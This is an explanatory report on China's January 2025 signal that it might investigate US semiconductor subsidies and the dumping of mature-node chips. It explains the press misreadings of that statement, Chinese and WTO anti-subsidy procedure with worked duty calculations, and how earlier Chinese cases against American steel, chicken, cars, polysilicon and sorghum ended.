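# China's move to investigate US semiconductor subsidies

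## What China announced in January 2025

On 16 January 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which investigates trade complaints from Chinese industry, said it would review requests from Chinese chipmakers for action against cheap US chips. The chipmakers complained that US government subsidies gave American firms an unfair advantage, and that those firms were selling older-generation chips in China at low prices. MOFCOM did not open an investigation that day, although much of the world's press reported that China was opening one into US chip subsidies. The formal chip cases it brought in September 2025 concerned dumping and discrimination, not subsidies.

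The announcement was a spokesperson's answer to a reporter. In the English translation on the newsletter csloh, the reporter mentioned accounts of unfair competition from US imports and calls for anti-dumping and anti-subsidy investigations, then asked whether the ministry had received such requests. The spokesperson replied that, according to people in the domestic chip industry, the Biden administration had for some time given "substantial subsidies" to American chipmakers, which had then exported low-priced chips to China and harmed Chinese producers. The spokesperson called the industry's concerns legitimate and said it had "the right to file for trade remedy investigations" (trade remedies are extra duties on dumped or subsidised imports). The spokesperson added that the authorities would review any such requests under Chinese law and World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, and would open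 investigations "in accordance with the law".

The spokesperson did not answer the reporter's question about whether anyone had filed an application, and named no applicant, saying only that the industry had reported a grievance and was entitled to file. *Chinese chip industry has right to file application for anti-dumping and anti-subsidy* (2025), an article in the state-run Global Times, presents the last part of the reply as conditional, with the authorities assessing an application "if domestic industries file" one. The csloh translation has no "if", so the word may be the newspaper's addition.

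### The chips and the two accusations

The complaint concerned mature-node chips. A node is a generation of manufacturing process, labelled in nanometres (billionths of a metre), with smaller numbers corresponding to denser circuits. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Response to USTR Section 301 Trade Investigation* (2025) says mature nodes are usually defined as 28 nanometres and larger. Officials and journalists also call these chips legacy, mature-process or foundational chips. The White House (2024) noted their use in cars, medical devices and defence systems, and they are also used in home appliances and communications equipment. Many are analog chips, which handle continuous signals such as voltage or sound.

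Chips for training AI models are at the other end of the range. Training requires enormous numbers of parallel calculations, so it needs processors with tens of billions of transistors, which only the most advanced factories can make. One of the US export rules from the same week covered chips with 30 billion or more transistors at nodes of 14 or 16 nanometres and below, according to TrendForce's *China to Investigate U.S. Chip Subsidies, Suspected Legacy Chips Dumping* (2025). A mature-node chip is cheaper and far easier to make, and may be used to steady the power supply in a washing machine.

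China imported close to 550 billion chips in 2024, for $385.6 billion, and most were older-generation parts, according to a Bloomberg article that tonyget reposted on an industry forum as *China Begins Probe Into US Mature Chip Dumping*. That is an average of about 70 cents a chip. These figures cover imports from all countries, so they give little indication of how many chips came from American firms.

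The chipmakers' complaint combined two accusations that trade law treats separately, subsidies and dumping. A subsidy is financial help from a government to a producer, such as a grant, a cheap loan or a tax break. The importing country may respond with a countervailing duty, an extra import tax no higher than the subsidy. Dumping occurs when an exporter sells a product abroad below its normal value, which is usually the price it charges at home. The importing country may respond with an anti-dumping duty no higher than the dumping margin, which is the gap between normal value and export price as a percentage of the export price. For either duty, investigators must also find that the imports caused material injury, meaning significant harm to the domestic industry.

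A company can receive a subsidy without dumping, for example if a chipmaker with a large government grant charges the same price in Shanghai as in Dallas. A chipmaker can also dump without a subsidy, by selling in China for less than it charges at home. According to the account that MOFCOM passed on, American subsidies led to low prices in China, but the spokesperson gave no prices or subsidy figures and named no product more specific than "mature process chips".

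### What the headlines made of it

The mismatch between headline and text is plainest in Inside Trade's *China launches subsidy investigation over U.S. legacy chip support* (2025), which begins by reporting that MOFCOM "will review petitions" from chipmakers. Other outlets reported an investigation in the text as well. Reuters, in the text that Malay Mail (2025) ran, wrote that China "will launch an investigation" at the industry's request. Bloomberg's report in The Edge Singapore, *China begins probe into US chip grants, alleged dumping*, described the investigation as already under way, in response to protests from local companies. Tom's Hardware's *China investigates whether CHIPS and Science Act harms its chip companies* also said that China had "launched an investigation". Ahmad (2025), in *China Investigates U.S. Semiconductor Subsidies Over Market Harm*, gave the same impression the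 next day.

Chinese state media misread the official wording, as foreign reporters did. Xinhua's *China to investigate U.S. exports of legacy chips* (2025) opens with the ministry saying it "would launch a probe" and mentions its promise to review applications only further down. CGTN's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025) also has China launching a probe. Wang (2025), in *China to investigate US exports of mature chips at low prices*, an article for the state-run China Daily, added that the ministry was acting "in response to domestic industry's application", although the article ends by noting that the industry has the right to file one.

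TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, then reported that companies had submitted applications. It cited the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, which cited Global Times, but Global Times had reported only a right to apply.

The stronger reading may partly be an innocent mistake. The reply ended with a line about launching investigations according to law, which reads as an announcement if the condition before it is left out. Beijing may also have been content to let that reading spread. Three state outlets adopted it within a day, which supports this idea somewhat, but it is still a guess.

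China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) opens a formal investigation differently, by publishing a numbered notice. The notice names the petitioner (the company or association behind the complaint), defines the product and its country of origin, and sets an investigation period, the past months whose sales and prices officials will examine. In April 2025, for example, *商务部公告2025年第20号* (2025), MOFCOM's Notice No. 20, opened an anti-dumping investigation into X-ray tubes for medical CT scanners from the United States and India, following a formal application from Kunshan Yousong Medical Technology. Anti-subsidy cases begin in the same way. *Dairy imports from EU face probe* (Zhong, 2024) reported that MOFCOM announced its August 2024 investigation into European Union dairy products in an online notice and said it would examine the applicants' qualifications, the products and their effect on Chinese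 producers.

The January statement had no notice, petitioner, product definition or investigation period, so no deadline began to run and no American company had a questionnaire to answer. DW's *China to start probing US exports of 'mature chips'* (2025) reported a coming probe but noted that Beijing had not said when it would start or how long it would take. The dumping case that MOFCOM opened on American analog chips in September 2025, by contrast, had a named petitioner, the Jiangsu Provincial Semiconductor Industry Association, whose request the South China Morning Post quoted.

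MOFCOM spokesman He Yadong had already used the phrase about a right to file in June 2024, when a reporter at a regular press conference asked about lobbying by Chinese industries, according to a Xinhua report carried by the Lao news agency KPL. Readers familiar with the ministry's habits would have taken the January reply as an invitation to file, and possibly as a warning to Washington.

### The industry association's statement

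The China Semiconductor Industry Association issued a blunter statement the same day. MOFCOM's spokesperson had referred to US subsidies in general, but the association named the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 (the CHIPS Act), which funds grants, loans and a tax credit for chip factories in the United States. In Global Times' English version, *China's chip industry group voices firm support* (2025), the association called the act a serious violation of "the fundamental principles of the market economy" and said that low-priced American chips had "seriously harmed" Chinese industry.

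The China Semiconductor Industry Association wrote in the Chinese original of its statement, *中国半导体行业协会:支持在中国发展的内外资半导体企业* (2025), that companies had told MOFCOM of a *suqiu*, a demand or appeal, to apply for investigations. It did not say they had applied, and most of the press was less exact on this point. Near the end, the association expressed confidence that the government would handle "applications and probes" fairly, which reads as if it expected some.

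The association was much less exact about money, writing that Washington planned to spend up to $280 billion on expanding chip manufacturing in the United States. The Reuters article *China probes US chip subsidies over ‘harm’ to Chinese mature node chipmakers* (Baptista) put the act's support for semiconductor production, research and workforce training at $52.7 billion, less than a fifth of the association's figure. Bloomberg counted only the money for attracting factories, about $39 billion.

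The association also offered its backing to "domestic and foreign" chip companies operating in China. European and Japanese chipmakers have large factories there too, as Liu and Wang point out in *China countermeasures target US mature process chips, TI underfire*. Cheap imports from the United States could also hurt those plants, which may explain why the association included foreign companies in a protest against foreign competition. The chamber of commerce for trade in machinery and electronics issued a similar message of support, and Xinhua reported that both bodies hoped the probe would help to level the playing field.

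The association's January statement is good evidence that the industry and the government were saying the same thing, but not that the industry said it first. Baptista notes that executives from China's largest chip companies make up the association's board, so it is in a position to know its members' complaints. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that the Chinese Communist Party controls every industry association in the country, and advises treating their coordinated statements as a guide to the leadership's concerns. It gave that advice about an episode six weeks earlier, when this association and three others responded to new US export controls within a day and urged Chinese companies to reconsider buying American chips.

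### The timing

China's reply came during an exchange of measures over chips. On Monday 13 January, the Biden administration unveiled export rules for advanced AI chips, with a three-tier system that tightened the supply to China. The next day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of abusing export controls "to maliciously suppress China" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*, 2025). More US controls followed that week, including the rule on chips with 30 billion transistors. The United States also put 25 companies based in China, including the AI model developer Zhipu, and two based in Singapore on a trade blacklist.

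None of those measures covered mature-node chips, but on 23 December 2024 the US Trade Representative had opened an inquiry into Chinese mature-node chips under Section 301, the US trade-law provision that allows tariffs in response to foreign practices that Washington judges unfair. The US alleged that Chinese state money had expanded capacity, pushed prices down artificially and hurt competition. In January 2025, MOFCOM's spokesperson relayed almost the same charge against the US.

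The Biden administration had four days left in office when China announced its investigation. Donald Trump would take office on 20 January, and All About Industries noted that his government would decide whether the American inquiry led to new trade barriers. In *China to probe US exports of legacy chips* (Song, 2025), Song Guoyou of Fudan University in Shanghai described the outgoing administration's measures as "a final rush" that tied its successor's hands. MOFCOM's response registered a grievance but left Beijing free to act on it, trade it away or drop it once Trump had shown his intentions. That flexibility may have been part of its appeal, though no Chinese official said so.

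### Retaliation or grievance

Most outside observers saw the move as retaliation. Bloomberg first called it "one of Beijing's strongest retaliatory moves so far" against American technology sanctions. In the updated text, Bloomberg Law's *China Begins Probe Into US Chip Grants, Alleged Dumping* (2025), it softened this to "potentially one of" them. Reuters described the move as the latest step in a policy of retaliation, alongside limits on exports of rare earth metals and an antitrust investigation into the AI chipmaker Nvidia. The Commercial Times report that TrendForce summarised suggested a different trigger, the Section 301 inquiry. That suggestion fits the statement better, since both the statement and the inquiry concern cheap mature-node chips, while the other possible trigger was a rule about AI processors.

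Still, "strongest" seems too strong a word for a reply that imposed no measures. Bloomberg itself thought the consequences were unclear. It mentioned higher tariffs, possibly aimed at particular companies, and recalled earlier Chinese action against American chip firms, such as the 6 billion yuan ($975 million) fine on Qualcomm a decade before. But that fine came from an antitrust case, while MOFCOM had raised the prospect of import duties, which work under different rules.

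MOFCOM and the industry association presented the matter as a commercial complaint. Song quotes an industry analyst, Ma Jihua, who supported that view, saying a probe would be "a normal action based on the market dynamics". But Ma also alluded to the export controls, saying that some American firms were withholding advanced chips from China while dumping older ones there. He added that China could risk a probe because it now had mature-node chips of its own.

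A dispute over chip prices lay behind the announcement and predated that week's politics. Its main target was Texas Instruments, a large American maker of analog chips with its own US factories. In May 2023 the company cut its prices in China sharply to reduce stock and win market share, according to the Chinese trade press cited in TrendForce's *China's Probe into U.S. Chip Subsidies May Target Texas Instruments* (2025). Sources told EE Times China that the company was quoting 5 to 10 percent less than Chinese rivals, even when that meant selling below cost.

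These are accusations from people in the industry. Dumping normally means selling abroad for less than the seller charges at home, so undercutting a local rival is not dumping in itself. But the accusations make it hard to believe that MOFCOM invented the complaint in response to the AI chip rules.

Texas Instruments' price cuts, which had angered its Chinese competitors, fit the complaint's dumping claim much better than its subsidy claim. The company received its CHIPS Act award, worth up to $1.6 billion, in December 2024, nineteen months after the cuts.

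## How a Chinese anti-subsidy investigation works

Two sets of rules would govern an anti-subsidy case against American chips. China's Regulations on Countervailing Measures set out MOFCOM's job at each step, and the WTO Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures limits what any member country may do. The Chinese regulations follow the agreement closely, in places almost word for word.

The State Council, China's cabinet, adopted the regulations in 2001. The WTO's *Notification of Laws and Regulations under Article 32.6 of the Agreement* (2002) contains a complete English text of that version, under which a trade ministry investigated the subsidy and a separate commission investigated the injury. The State Council's *Decision of the State Council on Amendments to the Anti-subsidy Regulations* (2004) replaced the trade ministry with MOFCOM from 1 June 2004. Under the State Council's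 *Anti-Subsidy Regulations of the People's Republic of China (revised in 2004)* (2004), MOFCOM also investigates the injury, with help from the agriculture ministry on farm goods.

### From petition to notice

A case normally starts with a written application from Chinese producers or a body acting for them. The applicant must describe the product, name the exporting country and the foreign producers it knows of, and give the volume and value of Chinese production. It must also supply evidence of a subsidy, injury and a causal link between them. Under the WTO agreement, "simple assertion, unsubstantiated by relevant evidence" is not enough. The grievance that MOFCOM's spokesperson relayed in January 2025 was little more than unsupported assertion.

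MOFCOM then checks whether the applicant represents the domestic industry. The producers who support the application must account for more than 50 percent of the output of all producers who take a side, and for at least 25 percent of total domestic output. Suppose firms making 30 percent of China's output of some chip support an application, firms making 20 percent oppose it and the rest take no position. The application passes this check, because its supporters make 60 percent of the output of producers who took a side and 30 percent of the total. If firms making only 20 percent support it, the application fails even if no producer opposes it.

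How much industry support a chip petition needs depends heavily on how it defines the product. The domestic industry consists of everyone in China who makes the "like product", meaning an identical product or, if there is none, one with very similar characteristics. A petition covering every mature-node chip would need backing from the producers of a quarter of an enormous and varied output, while a petition on one family of analog chips might need only a few firms. European and Japanese factories in China count as domestic producers, although MOFCOM may exclude a plant that has ties to the exporters or imports the product itself. This may be another reason the China Semiconductor Industry Association addressed foreign companies in its January statement, though the association didn't say so.

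MOFCOM has 60 days from receiving the application to decide whether to open a case, and may take longer in special circumstances. Before opening a case, it must invite the exporting country's government to consultations to clarify the facts and seek a settlement. According to MOFCOM's final anti-subsidy ruling on solar-grade polysilicon from the European Union, four Chinese producers applied on 17 September 2012, and MOFCOM invited the European Commission to consultations on 15 October. The two sides met on 26 October, and MOFCOM opened the case on 1 November, 45 days after the application.

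Under the WTO agreement, officials must also avoid publicising an application before they decide to open a case, so MOFCOM's silence about an applicant in January 2025 does not prove that nobody had applied. MOFCOM would ordinarily have decided by 17 March on an application it received by 16 January, and it opened no anti-subsidy case on American chips that spring. This is better evidence that nobody had applied, but it is not conclusive, because MOFCOM could have extended the period or rejected a weak petition.

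MOFCOM can also open a case without an application "in special circumstances", provided it already has sufficient evidence of a subsidy, injury and a causal link. The lack of a petitioner therefore would not necessarily have stopped Beijing from opening a case if it had that evidence.

When MOFCOM opens a case, it publishes a notice that describes the subsidies under investigation, summarises the injury claim and sets deadlines for comments. It also sends the application, without the confidential parts, to the known exporters and their government.

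### Questionnaires, deposits and duties

Investigators then send questionnaires to exporters and foreign producers, and can send one to the exporting government too. Exporters and producers get at least 30 days to reply from the date of receipt, which the WTO agreement sets at one week after sending. A dumping case depends on a company's own prices, but a subsidy investigator also needs award contracts and tax records that a government holds, so Washington would have to decide whether to cooperate.

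MOFCOM may also hold hearings and send officials abroad to check a company's records, if the company agrees and its government does not object. When a company or government withholds necessary information, MOFCOM may base its ruling on the "facts available", which can mean relying heavily on the petitioner's evidence. The WTO agreement also gives industrial users a right to be heard. In a chip case, these would include Chinese car and appliance makers, which save money when chip prices are low.

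MOFCOM then publishes a preliminary ruling on whether there is a subsidy, an injury and a link between them. If it finds all three, importers may have to post cash deposits or bonds equal to the estimated subsidy. MOFCOM proposes these deposits, the State Council's Tariff Commission decides on them and customs collects them. They cannot start within 60 days of the opening notice or last more than four months. In the dairy case that MOFCOM opened against the European Union in August 2024, deposits began on 23 December 2025, according to a ministry notice reposted by Webull. The notice cites Articles 29 and 30 of the regulations, which also cover deposits in the 2002 text.

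The regulations set no deadline for the preliminary ruling. In the polysilicon case, it came on 24 January 2014, almost 15 months after the opening notice.

After a preliminary ruling against the exporting side, its government can offer an undertaking, which is a promise to end or limit the subsidy. An exporter can also offer one, with its government's consent, by promising to raise its prices by no more than the amount of the subsidy. MOFCOM may suggest a price undertaking but cannot force an exporter to give one.

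MOFCOM has 12 months from the opening notice to finish the case, and can extend this by up to six months in special circumstances. Before the final ruling, it must tell the parties which essential facts it is relying on. It must end the case early if the applicant withdraws, if there is too little evidence, or if the subsidy, the imports or the injury is too small. It must also end the case if an agreement with the exporting government makes it unnecessary, and a catch-all clause in the 2002 text covers any other case that officials think it inappropriate to continue. These provisions make it fairly easy to drop a case as part of a wider negotiation.

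If the final ruling goes against the exporters, China may impose a countervailing duty. The WTO agreement encourages, but does not require, a duty below the full subsidy if that would be enough to remove the injury. Importers pay the duty, and each exporter normally has its own rate. An exporter that MOFCOM did not examine can get a quick review to set one. If the final duty is higher than the deposit, the importer does not owe the difference, and if it is lower, customs refunds the excess. China can also charge the duty on goods that entered up to 90 days before the deposits began if a surge of subsidised imports has done damage that is hard to repair.

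A duty lasts up to five years. MOFCOM can extend it if a review finds that the subsidy and the injury would probably continue or return without it. MOFCOM can also review a duty earlier, on its own initiative or at the request of an interested party with evidence. It has 12 months to complete any review. Companies can challenge a duty in a Chinese court or ask for administrative reconsideration, and their government can bring a WTO dispute, as the United States has done successfully against several earlier Chinese duties.

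### What counts as a subsidy

Trade law requires a subsidy to involve a financial contribution, a benefit and specificity, which is narrower than everyday usage, where almost any government favour can be a subsidy. The Trade Compliance Center's *Multilateral Agreements On Trade In Goods*, a copy on a US government website, contains the agreement's full definitions.

A financial contribution can be a grant, a loan, a loan guarantee or a purchase of shares. It can also be revenue that the government gives up, such as through a tax credit, or goods and services that it supplies, apart from general infrastructure. A payment that the government directs a private body to make also counts. The definition of a subsidy also covers income and price support. A tariff on Chinese chips may help American chipmakers at home, but it is not a financial contribution to them.

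The benefit is whatever the recipient gains compared with ordinary commercial terms. If a chipmaker borrows $1 billion from the government at 3 percent when a bank would have charged 5 percent, the benefit is $20 million a year in saved interest. Under the Chinese regulations, the benefit of a grant is the amount received, and the benefit of a tax credit is the difference between the tax legally due and the tax the company paid.

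The Chinese regulations value government share purchases at the full amount of capital that the company receives, but under the WTO agreement a share purchase confers a benefit only if it departs from the usual practice of private investors. MOFCOM would risk a WTO dispute if it counted the whole sum without making that comparison.

Specificity means that the subsidy goes to certain companies, industries or places rather than to the economy at large. A fund that only chip factories can use is specific, but a general corporate tax rate is not, even if it lowers chipmakers' taxes. A programme with neutral criteria and automatic eligibility is normally not specific either. Investigators can still find it specific if a few companies receive most of the money or if officials use their discretion to favour them. Subsidies that depend on exporting, or on using domestic goods instead of imports,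 are automatically specific.

### Injury and its causes

Material injury to an established Chinese industry can justify a duty, as can the threat of such injury. So can material retardation, which means that the imports are seriously holding back the creation of a new industry.

Investigators first look at whether subsidised imports have grown significantly, either in absolute terms or relative to Chinese production or consumption. Then they look at whether the imports undercut the prices of Chinese products, push those prices down or prevent increases that would otherwise have happened. Finally, they examine the condition of Chinese producers, including their output, sales, market share, profits, use of capacity, employment and ability to raise money. No numerical threshold defines material harm and no single factor is decisive, so MOFCOM has a good deal of room for judgment.

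A finding of threatened harm has to rest on facts rather than "allegation, conjecture or remote possibility", and under the WTO agreement the harm must be clearly foreseen and imminent. One relevant sign is a large, imminent increase in the exporter's capacity. This sign could matter for American chips because much of the new US money pays for factories, and a factory still under construction cannot yet have taken sales from competitors.

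Causation is probably the hardest test for a petitioner to meet honestly. MOFCOM has to examine other known causes of the industry's trouble and must not attribute their harm to the subsidised imports. The WTO agreement's examples include unsubsidised imports, falling demand, competition among producers, changes in technology and the industry's own productivity. Suppose Chinese makers of a power-management chip lose half their profits in a year. American imports have taken some of their customers, but phone sales have also dropped and three new Chinese factories have opened. MOFCOM would have to separate the effect of the imports from those of weak demand and domestic expansion, and only the harm from the imports could support a duty.

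The agreement is less clear about how directly the subsidy must explain the low prices. It requires that the imports cause injury "through the effects of subsidies", which seems to mean that investigators must show that a grant led to a price cut. But a footnote refers back to the paragraphs on import volumes, prices and the state of the domestic industry. If those paragraphs define the effects, MOFCOM would have to show that subsidised chips caused the harm, but would not need separate proof that the company would have charged more without the grant, which would help petitioners considerably.

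### Calculating the subsidy rate

Once investigators have measured the benefit, they turn it into a percentage that customs can apply to imports:

**subsidy rate = benefit allocated to the investigation period ÷ relevant sales**

To calculate a subsidy rate, investigators normally divide aid for one product line by that line's sales, and aid for the whole company by its total sales. If a company has received several subsidies, they add the rates together.

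A factory built with a large one-off grant may make chips for many years, so investigators in the United States and the European Union commonly spread a grant for buildings or equipment over the normal life of those assets. Some also add interest, since the company has the whole sum from the start.

Suppose a hypothetical American chipmaker receives a $600 million grant for equipment with a ten-year life. If the grant is spread evenly over those ten years, without interest, the benefit is $60 million a year. If the company's relevant sales in the investigation year are $3 billion, the subsidy rate is $60 million ÷ $3 billion, or 2 percent. China could then charge a duty of up to two cents on a one-dollar chip.

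If investigators instead put the whole grant into the year the company received it, the rate would be 20 percent, ten times as high, with nothing left to count in later years. The choice of method can therefore matter more than the size of the grant. Neither the WTO agreement's guidelines on measuring benefit nor the Chinese regulations in the WTO notification contain a rule on spreading grants. MOFCOM would have some freedom to choose a method, but the agreement requires a country to set out its method in its laws or implementing regulations and to explain how it applied that method in each case.

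MOFCOM must also end the case if the subsidy is worth less than 1 percent of the product's value, or less than 2 percent for goods from developing countries. If the invented chipmaker had received the same grant but had sales of $7.5 billion instead of $3 billion, its subsidy rate would be 0.8 percent, too low for a duty. A real American chipmaker's rate would depend on its awards, tax credits and sales.

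### The dumping calculation and the dichlorosilane case

The dumping margin, by contrast, depends only on prices:

**dumping margin = (normal value − export price) ÷ export price**

Suppose another hypothetical company sells a chip for $1.00 in the United States and $0.80 in China. The dumping margin is the 20-cent gap divided by the 80-cent price in China, or 25 percent.

The State Council's *Anti-Dumping Regulations of the People's Republic of China* (2004) set the same three alternatives for injury. The main stages are also the same, and a recent case against Japan shows how they work.

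On 7 January 2026 MOFCOM opened an investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that chip factories use to deposit thin films on wafers. It is a dumping case, so it concerns prices rather than subsidies. According to Xinhua's *China imposes provisional anti-dumping measures on Japanese dichlorosilane* (2026), MOFCOM issued its preliminary ruling eight months later, on 7 September. It found dumping, material injury and a causal link, and importers had to pay cash deposits of 80.8 to 99.2 percent from the next day.

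The deposits could have started in early March, when the 60-day minimum ran out. The normal 12-month deadline for a final ruling is 7 January 2027, and a full extension would move it to 7 July 2027. In July 2026, for example, MOFCOM gave itself six more months for a dumping case on Canadian pea starch, citing its complexity, according to an item linked from Global Times' *China finds dumping of Japan-origin dichlorosilane imports in preliminary probe* (2026).

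The rates differ by company. Stan (2026), in *China hits Japanese chip chemical with 99.2% duty*, reported 80.8 percent for Denal Silane, a joint venture of Denka and Air Liquide, and 99.2 percent for Shin-Etsu Chemical and every other Japanese exporter. A margin of 99.2 percent means that, by MOFCOM's calculation, the gas sold in China for about half its normal value. The parties had ten days to comment.

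Subsidy rates seldom come close to that. To reach 99.2 percent, a government would have to give a company almost a dollar of countable benefit for every dollar of sales. So a Chinese chipmaker that wanted a high duty on American rivals would have good reason to complain about their prices rather than their grants, if it could show a large enough gap between prices in the two countries.

Stan sees the dichlorosilane deposits as a quieter substitute for export controls. The comparison is useful up to a point, since a trade remedy draws less attention and WTO rules provide for it. But Beijing uses export controls to withhold Chinese goods from foreign buyers, while these deposits make a Japanese material more expensive for chip factories in China. A duty on American chips would have the same effect, and Chinese manufacturers would probably bear part of the cost.

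### The revised Foreign Trade Law

China's regulations on countervailing measures are based on its Foreign Trade Law, which the national legislature's standing committee revised on 27 December 2025. The revised law took effect on 1 March 2026 and did not change the basic anti-subsidy test. Under Article 47, China may act when imports receive a specific subsidy, directly or indirectly, and cause or threaten material injury to an established industry or materially hold back a new one. Wei's (2025) comparison of the old and new texts shows no new definition of a subsidy and no lower standard of injury. Covington's *China amends foreign trade law to expand countermeasure toolkit* (2026), a law firm's analysis of what the revision added, also reports no change to the test.

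Huanqiu (2026), a Chinese state-media outlet, said the revision made the legal basis for anti-dumping and anti-subsidy measures "more explicit". This is hard to see in the text on anti-subsidy duties. The description better fits the rules on circumvention, where traders avoid a duty by, for example, sending goods through another country. Article 54 now states that China may adjust an existing trade remedy to stop this.

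The larger changes give China other ways to respond to foreign trade policy. MOFCOM may now assess another country's trade policies whenever it sees a need, a power that Covington compares to the American Section 301 process. China may take "corresponding measures" when a treaty's dispute settlement system has stopped working and China has lost benefits as a result. Covington links this provision to the paralysis of the WTO's Appellate Body, which used to hear appeals in trade disputes. MOFCOM may also restrict trade with China by foreign companies that discriminate against Chinese companies and seriously harm their interests.

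The articles that grant these powers do not mention a petition from producers with a quarter of domestic output, or a subsidy of at least 1 percent. After March 2026, an anti-subsidy case was therefore one of Beijing's more demanding options for answering American chip policy. The new powers cannot explain Beijing's choices in 2025, because they took effect almost six months after MOFCOM opened its September chip cases.

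## How earlier Chinese anti-subsidy cases against US goods ended

Five of MOFCOM's earlier anti-subsidy cases against American goods give an idea of what a chip case might have led to. MOFCOM imposed duties in four of them, on electrical steel, chicken, cars and solar-grade polysilicon. The United States challenged the first three at the WTO and won most of its claims each time, but the rulings came two to three years after the duties. The polysilicon duties are still in force. MOFCOM dropped the fifth case, on sorghum, after three and a half months, while the two governments were holding trade talks.

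In each case, China investigated the same goods for both subsidies and dumping, and the highest dumping rate was above the highest subsidy rate.

| Product | Subsidy duty | Dumping duty | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical steel | 11.7–44.6%, cut to 3.4% in 2013 | 7.8–64.8% | April 2010 to April 2015 | Expired after five years |
| Chicken | Up to 30.3% | Up to 105.4% | 2010 to February 2018 | Lifted after a second WTO defeat |
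| Cars | 6.2–12.9% | 2.0–21.5% | December 2011 to December 2013 | Expired before the WTO ruling |
| Polysilicon | 0–2.1% | 53.3–57% | Since January 2014 | Extended to January 2031 |
| Sorghum | None | 178.6% (deposit) | April to May 2018 | Dropped, deposits refunded |

### The subsidies MOFCOM found

China first used its anti-subsidy rules in June 2009, when MOFCOM opened a case on US grain-oriented electrical steel, a magnetic steel used in power transformers. Prusa and Vermulst (2014), an economist and a trade lawyer, recount that two Chinese steelmakers, Wuhan Iron and Steel and Baosteel, listed 27 American federal and state laws as subsidies and later added ten more. MOFCOM investigated 28 of them. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) reports in *Countervailing and Anti-Dumping Duties on Grain Oriented Flat-Rolled Electrical Steel* that MOFCOM found a benefit in the "Buy America"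 provisions of the 2009 economic stimulus act and in state procurement laws.

The only two American producers, AK Steel and Allegheny Ludlum, got subsidy rates of 11.7 and 12 percent. The 44.6 percent rate applied to all other American exporters, but there were none. Even so, US exports of the steel to China fell from more than $260 million to less than $3 million in the year after the duties began, according to USTR's *U.S. Wins Trade Enforcement Challenge to China’s Duties on Steel* (2015). The duties probably don't account for the whole drop, because Chinese steelmakers were also adding capacity.

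In the chicken case, MOFCOM counted US payments to corn and soybean growers as subsidies, on the theory that the payments made chicken feed cheaper. WATTAgNet's *WTO rules in favor of US in poultry dispute with China* reports that the resulting subsidy duties were as high as 30.3 percent.

The car case is closer to a complaint about chip grants because it concerned money that Washington gave directly to manufacturers when it rescued General Motors and Chrysler. MOFCOM set subsidy duties of 6.2 to 12.9 percent on American cars and SUVs with engines of 2.5 litres or more, according to USTR's *US Wins Trade Enforcement Case Against China On Autos*.

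### Where the cases failed at the WTO

The steel dispute (DS414 at the WTO) produced the most detailed findings. The United States challenged MOFCOM's decision to investigate 11 of the programmes, and the WTO panel agreed with it on all 11. One was a 1981 tax law that, according to the United States, had stopped operating 27 years before the period under investigation. Another was an Indiana advisory service for the steel industry, but the petition contained no evidence that it had ever produced a study. A third was a Pennsylvania energy fund, and the United States had given MOFCOM a list of approved recipients that included no steel companies.

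China argued that a petitioner should need less evidence that a subsidy is specific, because a foreign competitor can rarely find out who received the money. The panel rejected this and required some evidence of a financial contribution, a benefit and specificity for each programme. China had little reason to appeal the point and did not. As Prusa and Vermulst note, MOFCOM had already concluded during the investigation that none of the 11 programmes was a subsidy it could act against, so the defeat did not change the duties. A petition about the CHIPS Act would meet the panel's evidence requirement more easily, since the Act's awards are recent, public and reserved for the semiconductor industry.

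A mistake in the calculation mattered far more. AK Steel and Allegheny Ludlum had not provided all the sales data MOFCOM wanted, and the panel accepted that MOFCOM could therefore rely on the facts available. But MOFCOM then assumed that all of the companies' sales benefited from the subsidies, although its own records indicated a lower share. In its 2013 recalculation, it accepted the American figure of 29 percent for AK Steel and applied it to Allegheny Ludlum too. The rate for both fell to 3.4 percent, according to Umejima's (梅島) legal analysis of the dispute, *中国の米国産電磁鋼板相殺関税及びAD税*. Correcting that assumption explains nearly the whole drop, since 29 percent of 11.7 is 3.4.

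MOFCOM had also set punitive rates for "all other" exporters without telling those companies what information they needed to provide. The United States won on the same point in the chicken and car disputes, DS427 and DS440.

MOFCOM also failed to disclose enough information. It relied on the "low price" of imported steel to find injury but did not show exporters the underlying price comparisons, so they could not contest them. It also let the Chinese petitioners keep data confidential without providing a usable public summary. China argued in part that the two petitioners would have recognised each other's figures. The Appellate Body rejected China's appeal over the price analysis and its disclosure. USTR's *World Trade Organization Adopts Panel and Appellate Body Reports in Steel Dispute* (2012) lists six further findings that China did not challenge.

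MOFCOM's price comparisons were also flawed because it compared average import prices with average Chinese prices without adjusting for differences between the products. In the chicken case, it similarly compared average prices for different mixes of cuts. This would be a serious problem in a chip case, where one company may sell thousands of designs at very different prices.

In its 2013 steel decision, MOFCOM tried to avoid the problem by dropping the price comparison. It argued instead that a growing volume of imports had forced Chinese producers to cut their prices. A second WTO panel, checking whether China had complied with the first ruling, did not accept this argument. In the first quarter of 2009, Chinese producers cut their prices by 30.25 percent, while the price of the imports under investigation, from the United States and Russia, fell by only 1.25 percent. Import volume was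 also falling. The United States said the imports had cost more than Chinese steel that quarter, and MOFCOM did not deny it.

MOFCOM's case on causation was weak for similar reasons. In that quarter China bought 19,400 tonnes of the steel from the two countries under investigation and 54,206 tonnes from everyone else. Chinese capacity and output had also grown faster than the market. The panel found that MOFCOM had not properly separated the harm these factors caused from the harm caused by the imports it was investigating.

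In the car dispute, the panel rejected some American claims. China Daily's *WTO circulates report on US complaint over Chinese auto duties* (2014) emphasised those rejections, while USTR emphasised that the United States had won nearly all its claims.

### What the victories were worth

The first steel ruling came in June 2012, 26 months after the duties began, and the appeal ruling came four months later. China then asked for 19 months to comply. In the 2013 arbitration over the deadline, it argued that its law had no clear procedure for carrying out WTO rulings on trade remedies, so it had to write new rules first. The arbitrator, Claus-Dieter Ehlermann (2013), gave it eight and a half months. MOFCOM completed its new investigation in about seven weeks, which suggests that China had asked for more time than it needed, and kept the duties.

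The United States went back to the WTO in January 2014. The compliance panel gave both governments its interim report on 17 March 2015, according to its final report. The duties ended on 10 April, before the public ruling in July. USTR credited its legal challenge with ending them. MOFCOM expressed reservations about the ruling and said the duties had simply expired, according to MLex's *Mofcom responds to WTO report on China's failure to comply with ruling* (2015).

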